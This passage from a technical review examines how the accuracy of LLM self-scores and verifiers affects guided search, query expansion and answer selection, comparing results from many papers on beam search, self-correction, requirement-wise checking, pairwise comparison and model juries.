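ALLIES would still return 1931, because a score of 0.9 passes the threshold and ends the search. The remedy protects a good branch from pruning, but it doesn't correct the final choice or prevent the search from stopping on a wrong answer.

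#### Reported gains

Joo and Klabjan tested maximin search with two small models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini, on four mathematics benchmarks. They report average gains of 17–35% over ordinary guided beam search. These gains are relative, so a rise from 10% to 12% accuracy counts as 20%. The table shows accuracy with at most 16 or 64 solutions in progress.

| Model and limit | Search | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
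|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 16 | Ordinary | 87.4 | 72.4 | 8.9 | 13.3 |
| Qwen, 16 | Maximin | 88.9 | 76.8 | 16.7 | 15.6 |
| Qwen, 64 | Ordinary | 87.5 | 76.6 | 15.6 | 17.8 |
| Qwen, 64 | Maximin | 89.3 | 78.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| Phi, 16 | Ordinary | 88.9 | 63.2 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Phi, 16 | Maximin | 89.8 | 63.8 | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| Phi, 64 | Ordinary | 91.4 | 66.4 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Phi, 64 | Maximin | 91.2 | 70.2 | 8.9 | 7.8 |

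These figures don't reproduce the 17–35%. At a limit of 16, the average relative gain is 28% for Qwen and 26% for Phi. At 64, it is 3% for Qwen and 9% for Phi. The average gains range from 1.3 to 4.0 percentage points. The two large relative gains come mostly from AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions. Qwen's rise there from 8.9% to 16.7% is two to three more correct answers per run. Joo and Klabjan's text also gives different AIME 2024 results from their table.

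The gains are still fairly consistent, since maximin search did worse than ordinary guided search in only one of the 16 comparisons. It also lost less accuracy when Joo and Klabjan added random noise to the scores on 100 MATH-500 questions. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, ordinary search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. The noise was independent for each score, so this experiment doesn't test how well maximin search handles the shared errors that the penalty is meant to address.

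### What carries over to query expansion

#### A lost path may be recoverable

Joo and Klabjan's accumulation result treats leaving the right path as irreversible. This is too strict even in mathematics, because a model can notice a mistake and start again. By their literal definition, almost any unfinished solution counts as viable if there is room left to correct it. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) shows that such corrections are common. It tested rules that end a model's reasoning early when its confidence is high. In 42.4% of the cases where these rules stopped on a wrong answer, the model would have reached the right one if allowed to continue.

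Query expansion offers another way to recover, because a different sub-query can find the same evidence. *ITER* (2026) examined 26,482 searches by a research agent and found that its sub-queries stayed similar and often returned the same documents. From the eighth search onward, only 3.9 of the top ten results were new on average. The agent ran these queries one after another, but queries on parallel branches probably overlap too, since they start from the same question.

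Suppose pruning removes the branch with the necessary evidence 20% of the time, as in the second row of the risk table. If the surviving branches find that evidence again half the time, the search loses it in only 10% of cases. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) found that refining a query or following up on a result was an effective way to recover from poor evidence. In *Harness-Search* (2026), a separate check could reject an attempt to stop, and removing that check lowered recall of relevant documents by 5.74 points. The paper attributes part of the check's benefit to later searches that found documents the earlier ones had missed.

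Recovery is far from certain, though. *QREF* (2026) found at least one fault in 47% of the query batches from WebSailor, a web-search agent. Vague batches were more likely to contain near-identical queries, so an agent that has missed the evidence may keep missing it for the same reason. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) similarly found that agents searching document collections relied on brute force and got stuck in unproductive loops.

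#### Short searches and early stops

Scoring errors can hardly accumulate over depth in ALLIES, because Sun and colleagues allowed at most two rounds. A pruned branch could have been expanded at most once. The search may recover a pruned branch in the second round, but not if a false stop ends it after the first. False stops may therefore do more damage than repeated pruning.

Stopping a search early can hurt accuracy because the first few retrievals add the most. Luo had a model answer 200 HotpotQA questions, and its accuracy was 34.0% after one retrieval, 43.0% after two, 46.0% after three and 47.0% after four. Stopping every search after one retrieval instead of four would lose 13 points, while stopping after three would lose only one.

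*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) found a similar gap on scientific questions. Accuracy averaged 61.5% when models stopped early without enough evidence and 74.2% when they stopped at an appropriate point. Part of this gap may arise because models stop too early more often on hard questions.

For an agent that runs dozens of searches, accumulation could matter much more, particularly if each new query depends on an earlier finding.

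#### Shared errors

The calculations above assume that scoring errors are independent. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* treats them as independent by construction, because the model generates and scores each candidate separately. But separate calls to the same model can repeat the same false belief, as in the bridge example. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges.

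When wrong answers share scoring errors, the independent model can overstate how quickly false stops increase with more answers and understate how often wrong branches fill the whole beam. Suppose again that each wrong answer has a 10% chance of passing the threshold, but now all of them pass or fail together. The chance that at least one passes is 10% for both four and 16 wrong answers, compared with 34% for four independent ones. But a second place in the beam gives much less protection, because the wrong answers score highly together.

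Voting over repeated scores can strengthen a persistent error. Iyengar shows that a majority vote amplifies the verdict that most calls return. If a wrong answer passes 60% of individual calls, it passes a majority vote of five calls 68% of the time. Voting can also raise the acceptance rate of right answers. In a large pool, it therefore lowers the share of accepted answers that are right only if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers.

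## Search experiments that vary the quality of the scorer

Calculations like these depend on assumed error rates. An experiment can avoid these assumptions by keeping the generator fixed and changing only the scorer, so that any change in accuracy comes from the scoring. The clearest examples use mathematics, programming and puzzles, where software can check which answers are right.

### Simulated scorers of known accuracy

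Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, built artificial scorers whose error rate they could set. Their generator, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries for 400 questions from the Spider benchmark and 300 from Bird, and Python programs for 500 GSM8K problems. The scorer compared the output of each query or program with the correct output to get a true score s between 0 and 1. It then returned s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise, so at τ = 0.8 a fifth of the scores were inverted.

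Such a scorer ranks a right answer above a wrong one with probability τ, counting ties as half, so its within-question AUROC is τ. Picking the one right answer out of several is harder. If one of five answers is right and the true scores are all 0 or 1, a scorer with τ = 0.9 picks the right answer 75% of the time, and one with τ = 0.8 picks it 55% of the time.

The experiment compared three ways of using the scores:

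- *Re-ranking* samples five complete programs and returns the one with the highest score.
- *Iterative correction* has the model revise its best program for up to ten rounds. It stops early if the score passes 0.99 or fails to improve for three rounds.
- *Tree search* builds a program piece by piece. It completes each partial program in several ways and gives it the best score among those completions.

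Tree search did worse than re-ranking and iterative correction on all three benchmarks when τ was 0.8 or lower. At 0.9, its accuracy rose sharply and it began to beat both. Iterative correction was usually no better than re-ranking until the scorer was perfect.

Taking the best score among several completions probably makes tree search more sensitive to scoring errors. A partial program with five wrong completions gets a top score if the scorer inverts the score of at least one, which happens 67% of the time at τ = 0.8 and 41% at τ = 0.9.

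Chen, White and colleagues conclude that the two more complex methods need a scorer with at least 90% accuracy to improve significantly on re-ranking. Their results support this only loosely. Tree search overtakes re-ranking somewhere between 80% and 90% accuracy, and the only statistically significant gains they report came from the perfect scorer.

### Real models as scorers

The experiments also used real models as scorers. A program's score was the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether the program was correct, which is nearly the same as P(True). The table shows results on Spider, where CodeLlama-13B answered 62.3% of questions correctly without search. The second column is the percentage of pairs in which the right program scored higher than a wrong one for the same question.

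| Scorer | Pairs ranked correctly | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B (self-score) | 58.2 | 57.5 | 51.7 | 55.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.0 | 58.3 | 52.7 | 56.2 |
| CodeLlama-13B, shown the program's output | 83.6 | 65.5 | 62.0 | 62.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, shown the program's output | 90.0 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
| Oracle | 100 | 71.0 | 76.0 | 76.2 |

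With plain self-scores, all three methods did worse than no search. Running the program and showing the scorer its output helped far more than switching to GPT-3.5-Turbo. The output is new evidence that the generator didn't have when it wrote the program, which is somewhat encouraging for retrieval, where each round also brings in new evidence. But an error message is a much more reliable sign of failure than anything in a retrieved passage.

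GPT-3.5-Turbo reached the 90% mark when given program outputs, but tree search still did slightly worse than re-ranking. Real errors may be more damaging than simulated ones because similar programs are likely to share them. The search also creates programs that weren't in the set used to measure that 90%.

GPT-4-Turbo was the best scorer on GSM8K, ranking 93.8% of pairs correctly, but Chen, White and colleagues left it out of the full searches because of its cost. The finding that models of the time weren't good enough to guide a tree search therefore doesn't cover GPT-4-Turbo on GSM8K.

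The worst failure came on GSM8K, where accuracy fell from 39.4% without search to 10.2% when CodeLlama-13B scored its own revisions. The model wrote explanations in ordinary English instead of corrected programs. These explanations couldn't run, but they received higher scores because they shared words with the problem.

Poor scorers also ended searches too early. On Spider, iterative correction averaged 1.3 rounds with a simulated scorer at τ = 0.6 and 1.7 rounds with a perfect one, because the poor scorer rated wrong programs highly enough to end the search. Even with the best real scorer, the search discarded some correct answers it had already found. Of the 37 Spider questions that re-ranking got right and iterative correction got wrong, 15 were cases where the correction process had found the right query and then replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher.

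*Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the generator matters more than the scorer. The experiments used puzzles whose solution is an arithmetic expression equal to 24. With Llama-3-70B proposing the steps, the success rate was 10.8% with a 2-billion-parameter scorer, 33.4% with an 8-billion-parameter scorer and 33.8% when Llama-3-70B scored its own steps. With an 8-billion-parameter generator, no scorer raised the success rate above 2%.

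The two studies are compatible. The 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models were about equally good at judging steps, so swapping one for the other hardly changed the scorer's quality. The results did change when the scorer's quality changed, as it did between the 2-billion and 8-billion scorers. Chen, Wang and colleagues also tried simulated scorers, and success rose with the scorers' accuracy. Their results show that a scorer can't make up for a generator that almost never proposes a useful step, and that a model's size is a poor guide to how well it scores.

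### Self-judgement compared with a reliable check

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested models that review their answers and try again. In one version, the software stopped the process as soon as the answer matched the true label. In the other, the model decided whether to keep its answer. Both allowed two rounds of correction.

| Model | Benchmark | First answer (%) | Stopped by true labels (%) | Own judgement (%) |
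|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Using the labels improved accuracy in every case, while relying on the model's own judgement never did. The comparison somewhat favours the labels, because a process that stops at the first right answer can't lower accuracy and gives the model extra guesses. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so two random guesses among the remaining four would raise GPT-3.5-Turbo from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% in the table. Most of that gain therefore comes from the labels and is weak evidence of the model's ability to correct itself.

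HotpotQA is the closest of these benchmarks to what ALLIES does, but the models answered from memory. With only 100 questions, GPT-4's drop from 49 to 43 could be due to chance.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) reports a similar comparison on puzzles with exact rules. GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it in a separate call, and tried again if it rejected the solution, for up to 15 rounds. In a second version, a program that checks solutions perfectly replaced GPT-4 as the judge. The four tasks, with 100 instances each, were the make-24 puzzle, colouring a graph so that no neighbours match, rearranging stacks of blocks (Blocksworld), and the same block puzzle with the actions renamed to hide their meaning (Mystery Blocksworld).

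| Task | Single answer (%) | GPT-4 as judge (%) | Perfect checker (%) | Wrong solutions GPT-4 accepted (%) | Right solutions GPT-4 rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 10.4 | 20.7 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 6.5 | 95.8 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 18.6 | 15.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 97.1 |

The last two columns come from a separate test on a prepared set of solutions and show two different ways a judge can fail. On graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected nearly every solution, including correct ones. The procedure returned its last attempt when it ran out of rounds, so it discarded the correct colourings it started with. ALLIES can lose a correct answer in the same way.

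On the make-24 puzzle, the problem was stopping on wrong answers. GPT-4 accepted 10.4% of wrong solutions, and only 5% of its first answers were right. At those rates, about 70% of the first answers it accepted would be wrong.

Overall accuracy doesn't show either problem. GPT-4 judged 72.4% of the graph colourings correctly, but it would have scored 76.4% by rejecting every one.

Stechly and colleagues also removed the feedback and asked GPT-4 the same question up to 15 times, until the checker accepted an answer. This solved 28%, 40%, 68% and 9% of the problems in the four tasks, about as many as with feedback. So nearly all the benefit came from repeated attempts and a reliable checker.

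### What newer models have changed

Self-judgement on planning puzzles has improved a lot since GPT-4. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of experiment with Gemini 1.5 Pro. On Blocksworld, accuracy rose from 49.8% for a single plan to 85.5% when the model judged its own plans, and to 89.3% when it took a majority vote over five judgements. A perfect checker gave 91.5%, so self-judgement achieved almost all of the possible gain.

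Much of this depended on the prompt. On a harder set of block puzzles, accuracy rose from 56% to about 80% when the critique prompt listed the rules and told the model to check each action against them and record the new state after each one. When the prompt asked only for step-by-step verification of the plan, accuracy was 57.5%. A scorer of retrieved answers has no such list of rules to check them against.

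Gemini 1.5 Pro was released before reasoning models became common. Those models plan far better. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 newly written tasks, the best conventional planning program solved 234, and GPT-3.5 solved none. These results are evidence of better answers, but they don't measure self-assessment because an external tool checked the plans.

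A model that gives better answers does not necessarily score them more accurately. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared how well models check their own solutions and those of other models. Models often favoured solutions that resembled their own reasoning, and training for reasoning could strengthen this tendency. Stronger models were less useful as judges of their own work but more useful as judges of other model families, probably because the mistakes a strong model still makes are the ones it tends to judge correct. The old finding that self-judgement makes results worse is clearly out of date for puzzles with explicit rules, but I would be wary of assuming the same for factual questions.

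### Guided search with more candidates

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested whether a fixed, imperfect scorer becomes a bigger problem as the search widens. They used two 7-billion-parameter generators, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, and two kinds of trained scorer: a process reward model, and a value model that estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer.

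They compared beam search with *repeated sampling*, which writes independent solutions without a scorer. They measured coverage, meaning the share of problems with at least one correct solution. The table shows how far beam search was ahead of or behind repeated sampling when DeepSeekMath solved problems from MATH, which run from level 1 (easiest) to level 5.

| Level | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
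|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.6% | −3.1% | +8.5% | −11.6% |
| 2 | +23.0% | −6.0% | +18.9% | −24.4% |
| 3 | +21.3% | −15.6% | +12.1% | −42.5% |
| 4 | +17.7% | −19.3% | +13.5% | −43.8% |
| 5 | +7.0% | −23.9% | +2.5% | −37.8% |

Guided search did better in every comparison with one solution and worse in every comparison with 32. The comparisons favored guided search, because its beam search generated eight candidate steps for each one it kept. It therefore used several times as much computation to get its lead with one solution, and with equal computation it would probably have trailed by more with 32.

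To find the cause, Yu and colleagues took partial solutions from the search and completed each one 4 or 16 times, depending on the benchmark. They called a partial solution valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed value-model searches, the generator produced valid partial solutions, but at some step the scorer ranked them so low that the search pruned them all. In the rest, the generator produced no valid partial solutions at some step.

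A comparison with an oracle, which always picks a valid candidate if there is one, supports the same conclusion. As the number of candidates for the first step grew to as many as 256, more problems had a valid candidate, so the oracle's results kept improving. Results with the trained scorers improved only slightly, levelled off or got worse.

Choosing survivors almost at random kept a valid candidate more often than taking the top eight of 64, by 6.1% on MATH and 11.2% on problems at a difficulty level missing from the training data. This was at the highest temperature, 10, where a candidate scored 1 is only about 10% more likely to be drawn first than one scored 0. The top candidates were probably often near-copies that shared the same mistake.

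Coverage differs from the accuracy a user would see, because someone still has to pick one of the 32 solutions and repeated sampling offers no way to do that. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) instead measured the accuracy of the final answer, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its matching process reward model on 23 mathematics benchmarks.

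| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over 8 solutions | 71.4 | 82 |
| Best of 8, by the score of the last step | 72.7 | 82 |
| Beam search, width 4 | 71.9 | 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2 | 894 |
| Oracle choice among the 8 solutions | 79.8 | 82 |

Best-of-8 uses the scorer only on finished solutions. Beam search also used it to prune partial solutions, but generated 2.6 times as many tokens as best-of-8 and did no better. Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly completes partial solutions to see how they turn out, generated 11 times as many. One odd result, 31.7% on a benchmark where best-of-8 got 74.0%, lowers its average. Without that benchmark, it would average 73.0% to best-of-8's 72.6%, which is still a very small gain for so many more tokens.

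The oracle beat best-of-8 by 7.1 points, which is the accuracy lost to the scorer's mistakes in choosing among finished solutions. Partial solutions were harder to score. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because a solution with a sound early step can still go wrong later. A search that prunes from the start relies on the scores when they are least informative. Cinquin and colleagues also found weaker correlations on benchmarks unlike the scorer's training data.

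These two studies apply to ALLIES only by analogy, because they used separately trained scorers on long mathematical solutions, while ALLIES uses an untrained self-score and runs at most two rounds. A self-score might do worse because it shares the generator's factual errors, or better because retrieval gives it new text to check against. Sun and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at a beam width of 2, which resembles the crossover in coverage, but their search was too small to show that the cause is the same.

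### An equivalent experiment on query expansion

The ALLIES search on Natural Questions is small enough to save in full. Without pruning, its two rounds would produce 12 answers. Generating and scoring this whole tree would take 47 model calls per question, compared with 33 for a two-round search that prunes. Researchers could then replay the search on the same candidates with different scorers, thresholds and beam widths, computing only the new scores.

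They would need two labels for each branch: whether its current answer is right, and whether continuing it can lead to the right answer. The first requires human judgement or an automatic check more lenient than exact match. For the second, they could sample several continuations of each branch, as Yu and colleagues did, with new retrievals at every step. HotpotQA marks the passages each question requires, so on that dataset software could instead count how many of them a branch has found, which takes less computation.

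Simulated scorers could then test two possible remedies separately. One scorer would rate current answers with a set accuracy, and the other would rate each branch's prospects. Even a perfect scorer of current answers would underrate some promising branches, as in the album example. If that perfect scorer barely improved the search, the system should score prospects rather than try to make its self-scores more accurate.

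The simulated errors should resemble real ones. Chen, White and colleagues inverted scores independently, which leaves out the case where several branches share a mistake. A second version could invert the scores of all branches that give the same wrong answer or rely on the same faulty extract.

Another useful experiment would use the true labels for one decision at a time. If the search used them only to decide when to stop, and used self-scores for everything else, the gain in accuracy would show how much false stops reduce it. Repeating this for pruning, and then for the final choice, would show which of the three decisions would benefit most from a better score.

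Two rounds probably aren't enough to test pruning properly, so the experiment should include deeper searches on questions that depend on several intermediate facts. It would also need far more than the 100 questions per task used in some of these studies. If two versions of a search disagree on 10% of questions, the experiment needs about 2,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference in accuracy.

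## Tests of more reliable ways to score answers

ALLIES gets each score from one call that returns a single overall number. In *FINEVERIFY* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one model still writes and judges the answers, but it checks each answer against each requirement in the question separately, and a fixed rule turns the results into a score.

### Checking each requirement

FineVerify is designed for *agentic search*, in which a model runs many searches before it answers. The model first splits the question into m requirements, and this list stays the same for every candidate answer. For each candidate, the model searches for evidence on every requirement and labels it "supported", "not found" or "contradicted". The score is

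s = (1/m) Σ φ(jᵢ),

where jᵢ is the label for requirement i, and φ is 1 for "supported" and 0 for the other two labels. The score is therefore the share of requirements that the evidence supports.

Suppose a question asks for a novelist who was born in a port, trained as a doctor and won a national prize with a first novel. Two attempts have produced two different names:

| | Novelist A | Novelist B |
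|---|---|---|
| Born in a port | Supported | Supported |
| Trained as a doctor | Supported | Supported |
| Won a national prize with a first novel | Not found | Supported |
| **FineVerify score** | **0.67** | **1.00** |
| Model's own confidence | 0.90 | 0.80 |

*Invented data, for illustration only.*

Choosing by confidence would return A, who fits most of the question, but FineVerify returns B because the separate checks found no evidence that A won the prize.

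The program produces and checks one candidate at a time. It stops at the first candidate that scores 1. If none does, it returns the best one, even if it was an early one. It also stores the results so that it doesn't check the same answer twice.

### Gains over plain self-confidence

Zhao and colleagues tested FineVerify on 564 questions from four benchmarks. Every method in the table except the single attempt uses four samples from GPT-5-mini.

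| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 59.2 | $0.11 |
| Majority vote | 60.1 | $0.41 |
| Highest self-reported confidence | 65.8 | $0.41 |
| Highest overall score after a search for evidence | 64.7 | $0.59 |
| Model combines the four answers | 66.3 | $0.48 |
| FineVerify | 67.4 | $0.45 |

FineVerify raised accuracy by 8.2 points, but self-confidence alone raised it by 6.6. FineVerify answered 380 questions correctly and self-confidence 371, a difference that could be due to chance. With Gemini-3-flash, FineVerify's lead over self-confidence was similar (76.9% to 75.5%), but having the model combine the answers did almost as well, at 76.8%.

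The extra accuracy is cheap, because most of the cost is in producing four answers and FineVerify often stops before the fourth.

Searching for more evidence isn't enough to improve a score. In the fourth row of the table, the model had the same search tools as in FineVerify but gave each answer one overall score, and this method did slightly worse than plain confidence. The result may understate the method, because *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) averages the score over several checks, while Zhao and colleagues ran only one.

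Selection accuracy, which leaves out questions where all four answers were wrong, was 88.5% for self-confidence and 90.7% for FineVerify. These figures imply that about 74% of the questions had at least one correct answer, so a random pick would have had a selection accuracy of roughly 80%. Perfect selection would have raised FineVerify's overall accuracy by about 7 points, to 74%, and any further improvement would have to come from better searches.

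FineVerify's advantage grew with more samples. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, its accuracy rose from 49.5% with one sample to 60.5% with four and 70.0% with 16. Majority voting barely improved, and choosing by self-confidence levelled off or improved slowly. One would expect this if each extra wrong answer is another chance for an inflated score. BrowseComp-Plus questions have about 13 requirements each, and a wrong answer is less likely to pass all of them by luck than to get one high overall score.

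Zhao and colleagues used FineVerify's checks to find possible errors in BrowseComp-Plus, confirmed ten among the 200 questions by hand, and corrected them before scoring the methods. Because these corrections could favour FineVerify, they also tested 150 other questions without changing any labels. Accuracy there was 53.3% for a single attempt, 62.7% for choosing the answer with the highest self-confidence, and 64.0% for FineVerify. FineVerify kept its gain over a single attempt, but it answered only two more questions correctly than the self-confidence method.

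### When evidence is missing

When Zhao and colleagues counted "not found" as support, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 60.5% to 50.5%, almost to the level of a single attempt. Giving "not found" half credit made little difference, with accuracy at 61.0%.

Searches rarely find text that refutes a wrong answer. In a sample of five wrong answers from GPT-5-mini, the model labelled 26 requirements "supported", 31 "not found" and three "contradicted". Under the normal rule, those wrong answers met 43% of their requirements, compared with 95% for five correct answers. Counting "not found" as support raises the scores to 95% for the wrong answers and 100% for the correct ones, which makes them hard to tell apart. In the invented example, novelist A would also score 1.00, and would cause a false stop if the model produced that name first.

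ALLIES's scoring prompt is more lenient than FineVerify's rule, since an answer without concrete evidence can still score up to 0.7 and survive pruning.

FineVerify's checks can also fail. Human reviewers agreed with 256 of 266 labels, but in five of the other ten, the model had accepted a requirement that a wrong answer didn't meet. One such mistake can matter because wrong answers often meet most of their requirements. In the sample from Gemini-3-flash, wrong answers met 81% of their requirements, according to the model.

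Splitting a question into separate statements can change its meaning. In one case, Gemini-3-flash split "nominated twice for a writing award" into one statement about a nomination for an award and another about a nomination for "a second writing award". Checking was also harder on the live web. GPT-5-mini's selection accuracy was 99.2% on BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection of documents, but 80.3% on a Chinese benchmark that requires web search.

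The method probably helps less on questions with only one real condition, such as when a driver's licence was first required. The model could still distinguish the date a law was passed from the date it took effect, but only if it accounts for the possibility that the two might differ. It did not make this distinction when it answered "1903".

### Comparing answers side by side

Sun and colleagues proposed ranking ALLIES's answers together to deal with ties. Later tests mostly use a simpler version, in which the model compares two answers at a time.

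Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, had models compare their own solutions in pairs and rate each one from 1 to 10. A larger gap between the two ratings makes a win count for more. The program first compares every solution with some others, then uses the remaining comparisons on solutions with similar results so far. This took one to three comparisons per solution instead of one for every possible pair.

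With 16 solutions per problem, comparing solutions instead of scoring them separately raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on the CodeContests programming benchmark from 66.1% to 73.3%, or 12 more problems out of 165. On real software bugs, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 28.3% to 33.3%. The gain didn't depend on using more computation. When both methods used 64 model calls in total for writing and judging, Qwen3-4B reached about 45% on programming benchmarks with comparison and 33% with separate scores.

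Scoring each solution separately often failed because the model gave nearly all of them top marks. On one problem, 12 of the 16 solutions got 10 out of 10, and the model chose one that was too slow to pass. Comparing solutions directly revealed the difference in speed.

Whether comparing answers helps can depend on how the comparison is worded. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, ran knockout tournaments between eight solutions. The judge compared each pair using five prompts, each about one aspect, such as logical soundness, and the majority decided the match. With GPT-5-mini as both writer and judge, this method solved 33 of 93 competition mathematics problems. Approving or rejecting each solution separately on the same aspects solved 27, and a majority vote over the answers solved 24.

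In another test on the same problems, GPT-5-mini judged solutions by GPT-5.2. Accuracy was 31.2% when it was asked only which solution was better, with five votes per match. Accuracy rose to 36.6% when it approved or rejected each solution separately on each aspect, and to 39.8% when it compared solutions on each aspect. A poorly specified comparison can therefore be worse than a well-specified check of each solution on its own.

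The gains on knowledge questions were smaller or less consistent. On 300 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, comparison by aspect produced two more correct answers than separate approval with GPT-5-mini and nine more with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Guan and Du ran every comparison in both orders and chose at random when the results disagreed. Partly for this reason, the method uses up to four times as many input tokens as separate approval. Tournament rounds also have to run one after another.

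A knockout tournament can easily eliminate a lone correct answer. Guan and Du's judges preferred the correct solution in 78% to 92% of matches against an incorrect one, depending on the model and benchmark. A single correct solution among eight has to win three matches, which at those rates would happen only 48% to 79% of the time if errors were independent. Most problems had several correct solutions, so an unlucky pairing did less harm.

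Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, gives the clearest warning that a more reliable scoring method can do worse when tokens are limited. In one test, GPT-5 gave both chat responses the same score in 60% of pairs. Asking it to compare the two directly achieved 61% of the possible improvement over random choice, up from 21%. But with four responses and a strict token budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response once. Comparing every pair requires the model to read 12 responses instead of four, because four responses form six pairs.

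### Averaging scores and using token probabilities

Averaging several scores for the same answer reduces random variation. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate four responses to each of 1,753 prompts. Averaging eight ratings instead of using one raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%, at five times the cost. Most of the gain came from the first three ratings.

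Much of this gain may come from counting ties as errors, since the share of ties fell from 20.4% to 4.5%. If every tie was between the best response and one other, breaking ties at random would have reduced the gain from 9.8 points to about 2. A search that already breaks ties at random could therefore gain much less from repeated scoring.

Adding one sentence to the prompt about what to look for, such as valid reasoning in mathematics, improved performance by 3 points with almost no extra computation. Variation between the repeated ratings was a poor predictor of errors, with an AUROC of 0.60.

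Token probabilities can break ties without repeated scoring. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use the average of all the possible scores, weighted by the probability of each:

expected score = Σ p(v) · v,

where p(v) is the probability that the model would write the score v. Suppose the model gives one answer a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, and gives another a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most likely written score is 5 for both, but the expected scores are 4.9 and 4.2.

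Written scores tied on 26.7% of pairs of attempts at command-line tasks, while expected scores never tied. One expected score was about as accurate as the average of 16 written scores. Averaging 16 expected scores raised pairwise accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.5%. Kwok and colleagues attribute this small gain to biases that the repeated scores share.

Removing ties also turns some of them into wrong choices. Kwok and colleagues scored one pair of attempts 100 times. The written score was higher for the correct attempt 12 times, tied 88 times and never higher for the wrong one. The expected score, on the same five-point scale, was higher for the correct attempt 69 times and for the wrong one 31 times. Breaking the written ties at random would have picked the correct attempt about 56 times, so the probabilities did contain useful information, but less than the disappearance of ties suggests.

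In a full test, Gemini 2.5 Flash used expected scores, repeated scoring and three separate criteria to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each task. Accuracy rose from 83.1% to 86.5%, a little over a third of the possible gain, since an oracle that always chose the best attempt would reach 92.1%. The method works most directly with models that expose token probabilities, but Kwok and colleagues describe a workaround for those that don't.

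### Using a different or trained scorer

A second model can catch mistakes that the first one repeats when it checks its own work. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, keeping only the accepted answers raised accuracy least when models checked themselves and most when they checked models from other families. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that every model tested on medical images was more likely to accept a wrong answer if the answer was its own.

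Gains were larger on mathematics and logic problems than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes about the same knowledge as producing it. Retrieved evidence could make factual answers easier to check, but the models had none.

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had other models solve each problem from scratch and used the most common answer to choose among 12 candidates from Qwen3-235B.

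| Selection method | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA, graduate-level science (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model scores its own candidates | 30.0 | 26.3 |
| Majority vote among the candidates | 36.7 | 33.3 |
| Agreement among different models | 56.7 | 35.9 |
| Oracle | 56.7 | 53.0 |

On AIME, the panel matched the oracle, although the test has only 30 problems. On GPQA, it gained little over a majority vote and stayed far below the oracle. Some of the AIME gain probably comes from the panel being better at solving the problems, since its own most common answer was right on 70% of them. Liu reports that a mix of models still beat repeated samples from one model when their accuracy was matched. Using a panel requires several models to solve every problem.

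Agreement fails when all the models share the same mistake. Liu calculates the chance that M models all give the same wrong answer as

s^M · E[(1 − p)^M],

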